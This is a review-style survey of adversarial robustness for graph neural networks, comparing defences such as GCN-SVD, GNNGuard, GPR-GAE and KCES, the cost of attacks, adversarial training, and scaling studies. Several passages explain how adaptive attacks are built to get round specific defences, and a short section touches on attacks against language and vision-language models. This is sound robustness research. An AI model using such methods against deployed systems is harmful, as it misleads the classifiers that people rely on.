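The measured gain depends on the baseline too. Lee and Park also trained a GCN in two rounds, using the first classifier's predictions as extra labels for the second. This involves no defence, but it raised accuracy at a budget of 0.5 from 29.3% to 37.2%. Against this baseline, GPR-GAE's gain is 24 points instead of 32.

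### Custom attacks on seven defences

By 2022, researchers had published dozens of defences and tested nearly all of them only with transfer attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 defences into categories and, before running any experiments, picked seven, usually the most cited in each category. The seven were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RobustGCN and Soft Median. They then designed attacks for each defence and tested them on Cora ML and CiteSeer.

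All seven were less robust than their developers had reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues scored each defence by the area under its curve of accuracy against attack budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. The adaptive attacks reduced this score by 40% on average, so the earlier scores were about 67% too high. Under the strongest global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft Median kept some advantage in some settings. Poor tuning cannot explain the result, because the team first tuned every defence to improve its robustness without lowering its clean accuracy.

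GCN-SVD did worst. Its accuracy fell to 24% and 9% in two of the settings on Cora ML, while guessing among the seven topics would give about 14%. However, Geisler and colleagues had measured a gain of nearly eight points for GCN-SVD when they used a transfer attack on the same graph.

The attack exploits the way GCN-SVD filters edges. Ordinary attacks waste much of their budget on edges that disappear when the defence keeps only the leading patterns of the adjacency matrix A. Gradients are little help, because they become unstable when they pass through the decomposition. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the filtered matrix with an approximation,

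filter(A + δA) ≈ filter(A) + δA ∘ W,

where δA contains the attacker's changes and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The weight in W is high for an edge that fits the leading patterns and will survive the filter. With usable gradients and these weights, the attacker can choose harmful edges that GCN-SVD keeps, many of which connect to nodes that already have many neighbours.

GNNGuard can cut a false edge between dissimilar papers but can't restore a deleted genuine one, and attacks on it worked unusually well when they deleted edges. Attacks on Pro-GNN at first succeeded only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Optimising the changes to the graph against several models with different seeds solved this problem.

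The first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop, and the one on GCN-SVD took three days. This is little work compared with developing a defence, but it requires an understanding of the one being attacked that a standard attack program does not provide. An adaptive attack can also be too weak. GCN-SVD's developers had tried one themselves, and it did much less damage than the later one.

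Mujkanovic and colleagues published their attacked graphs as a quick test for new defences. Testing a defence on them takes far less computation than a new attack. A defence that fails on these graphs is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. By their account, GCN-SVD would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the graphs designed to defeat it.

### Adaptive attacks in 2025 and 2026

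Three recent papers treat adaptive attacks differently, though they are too few to represent the field. Lee and Park used adaptive attacks as their main test on five graphs. They tried eight attack objectives and three block sizes for PR-BCD, then chose the combination that did the most harm to GPR-GAE. They compared GPR-GAE with older purifiers such as GCN-SVD only under transfer attacks, because each older purifier would have needed its own adaptive attack.

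Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD both as a transfer attack and directly against defended models, and found only marginal differences. They left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's method. Without such attacks, the small differences are weak evidence of robustness. A defence that cuts edges below a fixed threshold gives the attacker no gradient for those edges, so Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend switching such filters off while computing the attack.

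The omission may matter less when the gain is used to judge a defence that its operator keeps secret. Such an operator may mostly face transfer attacks, which Mujkanovic and colleagues accept are relevant to security. But developers usually publish their methods and code, so an attacker can at least guess which defence is in use.

Jia and colleagues tested KCES against Metattack, Nettack, DICE, a min–max attack and random changes, and against PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv. They describe no attack designed to defeat KCES. A supplement adds results for PR-BCD and LR-BCD, a variant that also limits the changes at each node, but they present both as further structural attacks.

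Such an attack looks feasible. KCES computes its scores from the graph and the features, so an attacker who has both can compute the same scores and add only edges that score too low to be deleted. The attacker wouldn't need the defender's exact provisional labels, since KCES's accuracy barely changed when Jia and colleagues varied the number of groups from 2 to 30. Each new edge changes the scores of other edges, but rescoring PubMed after each of 4,433 changes would take about five hours, at four seconds per rescoring.

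The attack might still fail, because low-scoring edges may do little harm. But Jia and colleagues showed that false edges score highly only for Metattack, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned against building a defence on the traces of a single attack. KCES's 83% accuracy on Cora under Metattack is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy.

### Two verdicts on GPR-GAE

Two of these papers report very different gains from GPR-GAE. On Cora, Lee and Park found that it raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 29.3% to 61.3%, recovering nearly two thirds of what the attack had removed. Jia and colleagues measured 53.1% without GPR-GAE and 56.2% with it, so it recovered only about a tenth of the loss.

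GPR-GAE learns to repair a deliberately damaged graph. Training adds three random false edges for every two genuine ones, then hides a fifth of all edges and gives the rest random weights. The network learns to score genuine edges near 1 and false edges near 0. This requires no topic labels and no attack on the classifier.

To score an edge, the network describes both of its nodes with eight filters. Filter k, for k from 0 to 7, computes

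Hₖ = Σₘ γₖₘ Ãᵐ H₀,

where m runs from 0 to k, H₀ contains the transformed features and à averages over neighbours without including the node itself. The learned numbers γₖₘ control how much the nodes m steps away contribute, and they can be negative. One filter might subtract a paper's own words and emphasise those of papers two citations away. A false citation between two papers with similar vocabulary can then still stand out if their wider neighbourhoods differ.

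After training, GPR-GAE replaces each edge's weight with its score, and repeats this up to five times. The classifier uses the final weights as they are, so a suspicious edge can keep a little influence. Lee and Park prove that the repetitions settle on a stable graph if each step brings any two nearby graphs closer together. In tests on 100 random pairs per dataset, the distance shrank to at most 28% of its original size on the best dataset and at most 46% on the worst. These results support stability, but a stable graph can still contain false edges, and an attacker would not choose changes at random.

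The threat models explain much of the disagreement. Lee and Park studied evasion, so GPR-GAE learned from a clean graph. Jia and colleagues studied poisoning, so it presumably had only the attacked graph to learn from. If Metattack uses its whole 25% budget to add edges, a fifth of the edges in that graph are false, and GPR-GAE learns to keep them as if they were genuine.

A result for random changes supports this explanation. GPR-GAE is trained to detect random false edges, yet in Jia and colleagues' test on Cora it recovered only a quarter of the accuracy that a GCN had lost to them. Shorter training may also have contributed, since Lee and Park trained GPR-GAE for 2,000 epochs, whereas Jia and colleagues give 200 as their default for all models. Training GPR-GAE on clean Cora and then applying it to the graph that Metattack altered would distinguish between the two explanations.

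The budgets are not comparable either. In Lee and Park's tests, a budget of 0.5 means half of the edges that belong to the test nodes, which make up a tenth of the graph. On Cora this is about 264 changes, or 5% of all edges, but the attacker can aim them all at about 270 test nodes. Jia and colleagues allowed about 1,300 changes across the whole graph. The smaller budget did more harm to the undefended GCN, reducing its accuracy to 29.3%, compared with 53.1% under the larger budget.

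A company with a trusted older copy of its graph is closer to Lee and Park's setting and could benefit substantially from GPR-GAE. If attackers may already have altered all the available data, Jia and colleagues' result is the better guide, and a gain of three points hardly justifies training a second network. Even the larger gain is provisional, because GPR-GAE's own developers ran the tests and used only two attacks, PR-BCD and LR-BCD.

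### When a defence removes every edge

Ngo and colleagues recorded no successful attack on GNNGuard on the Wikipedia graph Chameleon, whatever the method or budget, while a single edge change by FGA made a GCN misclassify 62% of its targets. GNNGuard resisted the attacks because it had removed every edge. It treats links between dissimilar pages as suspicious, and linked pages in Chameleon tend to be dissimilar. With no edges left, the model classifies each page by its own features, so changes to the links have no effect.

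Ngo and colleagues' way of counting successes hides this problem because they attack only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand. Nodes that GNNGuard gets wrong without any attack therefore do not lower its score. A network that ignores the links would get the same perfect score. Measuring accuracy over all nodes would reveal the loss.

A network that uses only the node features is also a useful baseline for other defences, because no attack on the edges can reduce its accuracy. Kipf and Welling measured 55.1% for such a network on Cora. In Lee and Park's strongest test, the GCN scored 29.3%, about 26 points lower, and GPR-GAE scored 61.3%, only about six points higher. The comparison is approximate because the data splits differ.

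On ogbn-arxiv, where the splits are the same, the features-only network has an accuracy of 55.5%, which is higher than any defence that Lee and Park tested achieved under attack. The best defence, GPR-GAE, reached 49.2% at a budget of 0.25 and 42.3% at 0.5, gains of 6 and 9 points over a GCN. An operator who expected attacks this strong would do better to ignore the citations. Without an attack, however, GPR-GAE reached 69.1%, so the choice depends on how likely an attack is.

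### What an attack costs

Attacks also take time and memory, both for an attacker and for a researcher measuring the robustness gain. Ngo and colleagues timed attacks on 50 targets in Cora and PubMed, with one edge change per target. For ogbn-arxiv they report times per target, which the last column multiplies by 50. That column excludes the one-time training of the model that the attacker uses to plan the changes.

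| Attack | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly random | 0.2 s | 1.8 s | 7 s |
| FGA | 0.4 s | 14 s | out of memory |
| SGA | 17 s | 18 s | 26 s |
| GOttack | 8 s | 154 s | 8.5 hours |
| PR-BCD | 159 s | 174 s | 11 minutes |
| Nettack | 20 s | 424 s | 17 hours |
| PGD | 111 s | 4,115 s | out of memory |

More computation did not make the attack stronger on PubMed, where PGD took 300 times as long as FGA and misled the GCN on slightly fewer targets. PGD's many steps help little when the attacker can change only one edge. Nettack chooses its changes one at a time, so it slows down as the budget grows. Its time on PubMed rose to 1,754 seconds for five changes, while PGD's fell slightly. PR-BCD takes about as long on PubMed as on Cora because it examines a limited block of node pairs at a time.

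FGA and PGD run out of memory on ogbn-arxiv because they need a dense adjacency matrix. Nettack fits in memory, but at the speed in the table, one run over budgets one to five would take about 210 hours, and the limit is 120. Only SGA, PR-BCD and the nearly random attack completed the full set of tests, and Ngo and colleagues ran them on two undefended models. Defences on large graphs are therefore tested against fewer kinds of attack, and a good result there is weaker evidence of robustness than the same result on Cora.

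The memory figures in the same paper are less reliable. Ngo and colleagues list 329 MB for FGA and 415 MB for PGD on PubMed, slightly less than on Cora. One dense matrix for PubMed takes 1.56 GB, so these figures can't be the peak memory of the whole attack.

An adaptive evaluation takes longer still, because the researcher has to attack each defence separately. PGD would need 17 hours to attack a GCN on PubMed with five splits and three runs, and a week for a defence ten times as slow. Adaptive attacks on all nine defences in the study would take more than six days even if every defence ran as fast as a GCN, whereas one transfer attack can be reused for all nine.

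This can bias comparisons in favour of defences that are slow or need a lot of memory. Researchers are more likely to test such defences on small graphs, with fewer attack steps or with transfer attacks only, and a weaker attack makes the gain look larger. Lee and Park suggest that the difficulty of attacking GPR-GAE on ogbn-arxiv could count as an advantage. This difficulty does protect against an attacker with one graphics card and a standard program. But other attackers could compute their changes on a different model or recompute intermediate results to save memory, so the missing test is better treated as a gap in the evidence.

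### Why attacks may be easier than defences

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, offer a theoretical reason why attackers so often defeat new defences. They study ReLU classifiers, networks built from additions, multiplications by constants and a function that turns negative numbers into zero. An attacker looks for an input x′ close to x that receives a different label:

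∃x′: f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A defender looks for weights θ that give every nearby input the same label as x:

∃θ ∀x′: f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x).

The attacker's problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Marro and Lombardi prove this by building a network that computes a logical formula, so that finding an adversarial input means finding values that make the formula true. For the defender's problem, they turn some of the formula's variables into weights, which must be chosen so that the formula holds for all values of the remaining variables. This problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even for a single input. If a widely believed conjecture is true, it would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

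Both results concern the worst case, over networks constructed for the proofs. They don't show that ordinary networks are hard to attack, and Marro and Lombardi's own experiments suggest the opposite. They used seven standard attacks to search for the smallest change that alters an image's label. On small networks, the smallest change found was on average only 2% to 5% larger than the true minimum. If an NP-hard problem can be this manageable in practice, Σ₂ᴾ-hardness does not prove that robust training is hopeless either. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that the gap matters in practice, because similar gaps do in logic problems.

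Hardness describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, so small cases can still be easy. An attacker who may change one edge of Cora after training has 3.7 million options. At one millisecond per forward pass, a program could try them all in about an hour, and because each pass classifies every node, it would find the exact worst case for all targets at once. The same search would work on a defended model, without gradients or a custom attack. If the attacker may change two edges, the search would take more than 200 years.

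The theorem concerns the difficulty of finding robust weights within a given family of models, usually while keeping accuracy high. A robust model can still be easy to find. For example, GNNGuard became perfectly robust to edge changes on Chameleon by deleting all the edges. The proofs cover small numerical changes to an input, such as the pixels of an image. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of edge changes misleads a GNN, but extending the hardness results to attacks on edges would need a separate proof.

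Many of the failures on graphs can be explained more simply. GCN-Jaccard failed after half an hour's work because its rule for deleting edges is easy to evade, and the complexity of training had little to do with it.

Marro and Lombardi also show that moving the work from training to prediction can reverse the asymmetry. Their Counter-Attack method attacks each input before accepting its label, to check whether a small change to the input could alter the label. With an exact attack, running this defence is NP-hard, and defeating it with a somewhat larger change is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. A graph version could use PR-BCD, which takes about 3.5 seconds per node on PubMed, so checking the whole graph once would take about 19 hours. But because PR-BCD is not exact, a node could pass the check and still be vulnerable.

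## How much robustness extra computation buys

A defence that runs for longer is worth the extra time only if it also gives more robustness. Let R(C) be the accuracy under attack when a defence uses an amount C of computation. The marginal return on additional computation ΔC is

[R(C + ΔC) − R(C)] / ΔC,

measured, for example, in percentage points per extra hour of training. Both values of R have to come from the same strong attack, because a weak one can show a return that does not exist. Adversarial training suits this question well, since its developers decide how much computation to spend when they set the number of attack steps. Most of the detailed measurements concern image classifiers, where the attacker slightly changes the pixels of an image instead of the edges of a graph.

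### What each attack step adds to training

An ordinary training update uses a forward pass to compute the predictions and a backward pass to compute how to change the weights. Adversarial training first runs k attack steps, each with its own forward and backward pass, so one update takes about k + 1 times as long.

For images this rule is slightly too high. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted about twice as many operations in a full backward pass as in a forward pass, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the inputs and the weights of each layer. An attack changes only the image, so it can skip the weight gradients, and its backward pass takes about as many operations as a forward pass. An ordinary update therefore takes as much computation as 3 forward passes, and an adversarial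 update with k attack steps takes as much as 2k + 3. With the usual ten steps, the ratio of adversarial to ordinary computation is 7.7 instead of 11. Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at 9 because they use TRADES, a training objective that processes both the clean and the attacked image.

The rule can underestimate the computation needed on graphs. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) ran 20 attack steps in every epoch, then ran the same attack on the validation graph to decide when to stop training, for a total of about 41 pairs of passes per epoch. An attack step can also take more computation than an ordinary pass. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park use a training attack that processes a block of one million node pairs at a time, nearly 200 times the number of edges in Cora.

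Adversarial training is still possible on larger graphs. Gosch and colleagues trained against LR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv using less than 20 GB of memory and about ten seconds per epoch. A run of 3,000 epochs, their maximum, would take more than eight hours.

The extra time also depends on how training finds the worst case. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) presents a defence against an attacker who changes training labels. A second network identifies labelled nodes that fit badly with their neighbours, and training gives these nodes whichever wrong label increases the error most. This avoids an inner loop of gradient steps, but each round updates two networks of the same architecture.

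### Cheap training that passes weak tests

The obvious way to save time is to use a single attack step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

A single gradient step finds an adversarial image if the error L changes almost linearly over the permitted range. PGD for images, the forerunner of the graph attack, relies less on that assumption because it takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

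A network trained only against FGSM can learn to make the assumption false, so that its gradients point in harmless directions and the attack fails even though harmful images still exist nearby. Bhat, Tsipras and Madry (2019) demonstrated this in *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained with one-step attacks scored 98.55% against a one-step attack computed on itself, about the same as on clean images. When they computed an equally strong attack on a different network and transferred it, accuracy fell to 27.16%, even though transfer attacks are usually easier to withstand than direct ones.

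Four steps were not enough either, as that network scored 99.98% against its own attack but 54.18% against a transferred one. With eight steps, accuracy stayed above 93% whichever network the attack came from, and the network trained with 128 steps was robust to the same range of attacks. In this experiment, the first few steps therefore mostly made the network appear robust, the next few made it much more robust, and the last 120 added little.

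Bhat and colleagues cut training time from four hours to nine minutes by using fewer steps and computing attacks on several graphics cards in parallel. Only using fewer steps reduces the total computation.

Later researchers called a sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through single-step training, robustness to strong attacks collapses to almost nothing, while clean accuracy stays high. Much of the work on fast adversarial training is about preventing this collapse without returning to many attack steps.

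### Fast methods under equal conditions

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared 21 training methods on three sets of small photographs: CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes; CIFAR-100, which has 100; and Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images. Within each set, every method trained the same 18-layer network for 100 epochs, with three random seeds and no additional data. The main test was AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

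The table includes five of the fast methods. FGSM-AT is plain single-step training. FGSM-RS-CS starts from a random change to the image and makes training converge more smoothly. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises inconsistent predictions on nearby images. SSAT uses a theoretical analysis of catastrophic overfitting to guide training. PGD-AT is the slower multi-step method, and PGD-AT-WA adds weight averaging (a running average of the network's weights).

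| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | 37.3% | 33 | 16.6% | 14.9% | 135 |
| SSAT | 38.3% | 35 | 18.8% | 11.9% | 158 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 30 | 26.2% | 18.7% | 167 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 26.6% | 19.9% | 191 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 | 14.4% | 10.2% | 255 |
| PGD-AT | 44.3% | 116 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 476 |
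| PGD-AT-WA | 50.5% | 117 | 26.9% | 19.8% | 476 |

On CIFAR-10, going from FGSM-RS-CS to LIET adds 1.35 points of robustness and takes 13 minutes longer, a gain of about six points per hour. Going from NuAT to PGD-AT-WA adds 0.39 points and takes 68 minutes longer, or about a third of a point per hour. On Tiny-ImageNet, the extra time does not improve robustness, because LIET matches PGD-AT-WA in 40% of the time.

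Weight averaging improves robustness far more for the added training time than extra attack steps do. It raised PGD-AT's robustness by six points on CIFAR-10 and lengthened training by about 1%. The fast methods also use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD-AT-WA. Comparing them with plain PGD-AT would credit them with a gain that comes from averaging.

Whether SSAT beats plain PGD-AT depends on the attack used to test it. On CIFAR-10, SSAT scored 51.5% under a 50-step PGD attack, five points more than PGD-AT, but it scored six points less than PGD-AT under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao also used a 10-step PGD attack to choose which saved version of each network to test, which can favour a version whose robustness is partly illusory.

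An average can also hide a run in which robustness collapsed. ELLE, which encourages the error to change linearly around each image, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these figures, so a user who trains only once could get either result.

A method that is robust on an easy dataset may not be robust on a harder one. NuAT was the second most robust method on CIFAR-10 and the least robust on Tiny-ImageNet. Some methods save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradients of earlier rounds, came within 0.3 points of LIET on Tiny-ImageNet but needed 18.6 GB of memory, compared with LIET's 4.6 GB.

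### On graphs, the return depends on the architecture

Xu and colleagues reported early gains from adversarial training on graphs, but they also used self-training, in which a first model's predictions serve as extra labels for a second. Gosch and colleagues tested the two methods separately on Cora and found that self-training, which takes less computation, accounted for most of the gain. Adversarial training without self-training could even reduce robustness.

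The transductive setting exaggerates the benefit further, because the first model labels the test papers using the clean graph, and the second model can become robust by memorising these labels. Gosch and colleagues showed this with GPRGNN, a classifier that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance, from zero to ten steps away. After adversarial training with a very large budget, it lost at most 1.4 points on Cora when an attacker made as many changes as the graph has edges. A program could achieve the same robustness without any attack steps by storing the clean graph and ignoring the altered one.

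Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the test nodes out of training, as did Lee and Park. Both teams compared self-training alone with self-training plus adversarial training on four architectures. GCN and APPNP combine neighbours by a fixed rule, while the graph attention network (GAT) and GPRGNN learn to weight them. The table shows accuracy on Cora under PR-BCD, with a budget of 0.25 in Gosch and colleagues' tests and 0.5 in Lee and Park's.

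| Architecture | Self-training (Lee and Park) | With adversarial training | Change in points | Change in points (Gosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 37.2% | 34.6% | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| APPNP | 37.7% | 37.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| GAT | 24.8% | 39.0% | +14.2 | +16.9 |
| GPRGNN | 36.8% | 48.5% | +11.7 | +5.5 |

The same architectures benefit in both sets of results. For GCN and APPNP, dozens of extra passes per epoch produced no measurable gain in robustness. These models combine information from neighbours by a fixed rule, which leaves them little room to adapt to false edges, whereas GAT and GPRGNN can learn to rely on neighbours less. GAT's large gain mostly makes up for a poor start. It ends less than two points above a self-trained GCN, and its results vary by about seven points between runs.

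An ordinarily trained GCN scored only 29.3% in Lee and Park's test. Adversarial training appears to add 5.3 points to that score, but self-training alone adds more.

In Gosch and colleagues' results on Cora, a GCN scored 44.1% at a budget of 0.25. Replacing it with GPRGNN added 7.9 points, self-training added another 8.8, and adversarial training added a further 5.5. Self-training requires roughly one additional training run. Adversarial training added the least, although it multiplies the work of every epoch by about forty.

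Adversarial training is more useful to someone who expects stronger attacks. In Lee and Park's tests, it raised GPRGNN's accuracy by 2.5 points at an attack budget of 0.1, 9.3 points at 0.25 and 11.7 points at 0.5, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. At a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained GPRGNN still reached only 48.5%, compared with roughly 55% for a network that ignores the citations. In the same test, the purifier GPR-GAE brought an ordinarily trained GPRGNN to 64.2%.

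GPRGNN may gain some of its robustness by relying less on the graph. On a small social network, Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training without a limit on the changes at each node produced a model that made almost no use of the connections. On Cora, the adversarially trained GPRGNN must still use the graph, because it reached 79.5% accuracy on the clean graph, far more than the papers' words alone would allow. On ogbn-arxiv, an attacker had to change twice as many edges to push the adversarially trained model's accuracy below that of a network that doesn't use the graph.

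### Scaling up image models

A developer with a large budget can also enlarge the network, train for longer or add data. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 hours on graphics cards. They divided the range of computation into 19 intervals, took the most robust model from each and fitted the curve

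accuracy = c · (operations)^0.01.

Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in computation would take nearly nine times as much electricity.

The curve describes the training methods in the study and does not limit what other methods can achieve. Its formula implies that going from 60% to 70% would require about five million times the computation, though that figure is very uncertain because the exponent is rounded. Other researchers had already reached 71% with better methods and data.

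Implementation details also mattered more than scale. Debenedetti and colleagues reimplemented a method with a published accuracy of 63.58% but obtained 59.92%, and they did not find the reason. On their own curve of accuracy against computation, closing that gap through scale alone would take several hundred times as much computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a better return by increasing the amount of data along with the size of the network. Generative models supplied the additional images, up to 500 million of them. Their formula for the error on a mixture of clean and attacked images is

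L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, A and B are constants, and E is the error that neither can remove. With perfect synthetic images, E is 0.48. They convert error to accuracy under attack with the line 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives a ceiling of about 90%. For images from one of their best generators, E is 0.56 and the ceiling is 84%.

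If a developer divides computation optimally between N and D, the removable error shrinks in proportion to C^−0.117, where the exponent is 0.24 × 0.23 / (0.24 + 0.23). Ten times the computation therefore closes about 24% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues scored 73.7% under AutoAttack. A tenfold increase in computation would raise that score by nearly four percentage points with perfect images and by a little over two with the real generator. The next tenfold increase would add less. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics cards.

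No amount of computation would recover all of the missing accuracy. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model, and GPT-4 also classified them. The team judged 727 of these images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without these images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.5%. The sample of people is very small, but their estimated accuracy of 90% on all the attacked images agrees with the ceiling from the formula.

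Robustness depends on how developers use computation as well as how much they use. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.6%, about one point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and used the same amount of training computation. The smaller network processed more images during training and needs less than a third of the operations for each prediction. By the team's formula, halving the size of an optimal network requires only about 10% more training, which is worthwhile for anyone who makes many predictions.

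These exponents should not be applied to GNNs, because Cora has only 2,708 papers and nobody can generate 500 million realistic new ones.

### Spending computation at prediction time

A defence can also use extra computation for each prediction, as randomised smoothing on graphs does. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) examines this approach for vision-language models, which take images and text. It hypothesises that extra computation at prediction time can improve robustness considerably if training has prepared the model to follow security rules on attacked inputs. Without that preparation, computation that improves results on clean inputs does not necessarily help under attack. If this is right, the benefits of computation in training and in prediction depend on each other, and a developer who measures one while neglecting the other may wrongly conclude that the one measured has no value.

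The experiments mostly used smaller models, and adversarial training could lower performance on ordinary inputs. The paper cites concurrent work in which longer reasoning increased the risk, either because attackers could see the reasoning or because the model acted autonomously. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* avoids this problem in some of its tests by lengthening the prompt instead of the model's output.

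Evidence on whether larger language models are more robust is similarly mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews earlier studies in which larger models resisted some attacks better but had other problems that worsened with scale. It also notes that many attacks succeed more often when the attacker has more computation. R therefore depends on both the defender's and the attacker's budgets, and an experiment that fixes the attacker's budget measures only part of the return. Doubling the defender's computation gains very little if the attacker can restore the old success rate with 10% more, but it may be well worthwhile if the attacker needs ten times as much.

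## Ways of weighing cost against robustness

The marginal return describes one defence at different amounts of computation. Choosing between defences is harder, because the fastest may need a lot of memory and the most robust may be slow. A user needs a rule for weighing time and memory against robustness, and different rules can lead to different choices from the same figures.

### Four rules and their premises

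A simple rule is to divide the robustness gain by the extra time or memory that the defence needs compared with an undefended model. This suits an organisation with many graphs to protect and too little computing time for all of them. With one spare minute, it could run a defence that adds 0.14 seconds on about 430 graphs, but one that adds 4.1 seconds on only 14. The rule makes less sense for a single graph, because applying a fast defence three times does not triple the gain.

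A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. People with different priorities can agree on the frontier because it assumes only that less time, less memory and more accuracy are better. However, they still have to choose a method from this shortlist.

Under a fixed budget, the user sets limits on time and memory and chooses the most robust method within them. This assumes that the limits are real and that unused time or memory has no value. If the limits equal the time and memory used by a method on the frontier, no other method within those limits is more robust.

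With an exchange rate, the user converts everything, including wrong predictions, into money and picks the method with the lowest total. This always gives an answer, but someone has to put a price on a wrong prediction and estimate how likely an attack is.

### The rules applied to PubMed

Jia and colleagues published times, memory use and accuracies for the same methods on PubMed, which is enough to try all four rules. AirGNN, which has not appeared above, sets separately for each node how much the average over its neighbours replaces the node's own features. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

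| Method | Time | Memory | Accuracy under Metattack | Points gained per extra second | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.30 s | 1,484 MB | 46.08% | – | yes |
| AirGNN | 2.44 s | 3,304 MB | 84.83% | 277 | yes |
| NoisyGNN | 2.68 s | 1,728 MB | 47.17% | 2.9 | yes |
| GCN-Jaccard | 3.46 s | 1,490 MB | 84.22% | 33 | yes |
| KCES | 6.40 s | 1,539 MB | 86.45% | 10 | yes |
| GCN-SVD | 6.55 s | 6,266 MB | 82.75% | 8.6 | no |
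| GPR-GAE | 24.56 s | 3,456 MB | 48.32% | 0.10 | no |
| GNNGuard | 415 s | 9,689 MB | 83.37% | 0.09 | no |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 s | 17,518 MB | 72.08% | 0.004 | no |

Jia and colleagues measured the table's times and memory use with a Metattack budget of 10% of the edges, and its accuracies with a budget of 25%. The more heavily attacked graph has at most 14% more edges, so the difference in budget probably changes the times only slightly. An adaptive attack could also change how the defences rank by accuracy.

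AirGNN gains 277 percentage points of accuracy per extra second, compared with 10 for KCES. But KCES ends up 1.6 points more accurate, which would mean about 320 more papers classified correctly if the difference holds for the whole graph. A user who only needs to protect PubMed would surely wait four more seconds for that improvement.

The figure of 277 is also sensitive to small changes in timing, because it is calculated by dividing by a difference of only 0.14 seconds. Jia and colleagues don't report how much their timings varied. AirGNN's ratio would fall to 161 if it had taken a tenth of a second longer, and rise to 969 if it had taken a tenth of a second less. The ratio depends even more on the attack. Under DICE, AirGNN gains only 1.4 points of accuracy, or 10 per extra second. Under random changes, it is a point less accurate than the undefended GCN, so its ratio is negative.

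GCN-Jaccard ranks first if the ratio uses memory instead of time. It needs only 6 MB more than the GCN and gains 6.4 points per extra megabyte, compared with 0.02 for AirGNN. The ratio per second is also a problem for very slow methods, since GPR-GAE scores slightly higher than GNNGuard even though GNNGuard is 35 points more accurate. Ngo and colleagues, using different code, measured 4.39 seconds for GNNGuard, which would raise its ratio to about 18 and put it ahead of KCES.

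The frontier depends less on that timing. Even if GNNGuard takes only 4.39 seconds, GCN-Jaccard is faster, uses less memory and is more accurate. GCN-Jaccard also beats GCN-SVD, GPR-GAE and Pro-GNN on all three criteria, so if these figures are right, there is no reason to choose GNNGuard or those three.

NoisyGNN's place on the frontier depends on a gain in accuracy of only 1.1 points over the plain GCN. AirGNN is faster and much more accurate but needs more memory, and GCN-Jaccard needs less memory but takes 0.78 seconds longer. Under three of the four other attacks that Jia and colleagues tried on PubMed, NoisyGNN was less accurate than the GCN, which would remove it from the frontier.

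Each added criterion also gives a weak method another way to stay on the frontier. The frontier consists of the GCN, AirGNN and KCES if only time and accuracy count, and of the GCN, GCN-Jaccard and KCES if only memory and accuracy count.

With a fixed budget, the best defence depends on the time and memory available. AirGNN is the best choice for a user with three seconds and plenty of memory. If the same user has only 2 GB of memory, the best choice is NoisyGNN, although it adds little robustness. Five seconds and 2 GB are enough for GCN-Jaccard, and KCES is the best choice for any budget of at least 6.4 seconds and 1,539 MB.

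KCES would miss a 6.3-second limit by only a tenth of a second, so it matters how firm the limit is. Graphics card memory is usually a firm limit, while a time limit is often just a preference. The measured time should also include the search for settings, which brings the total for KCES to about 25 seconds.

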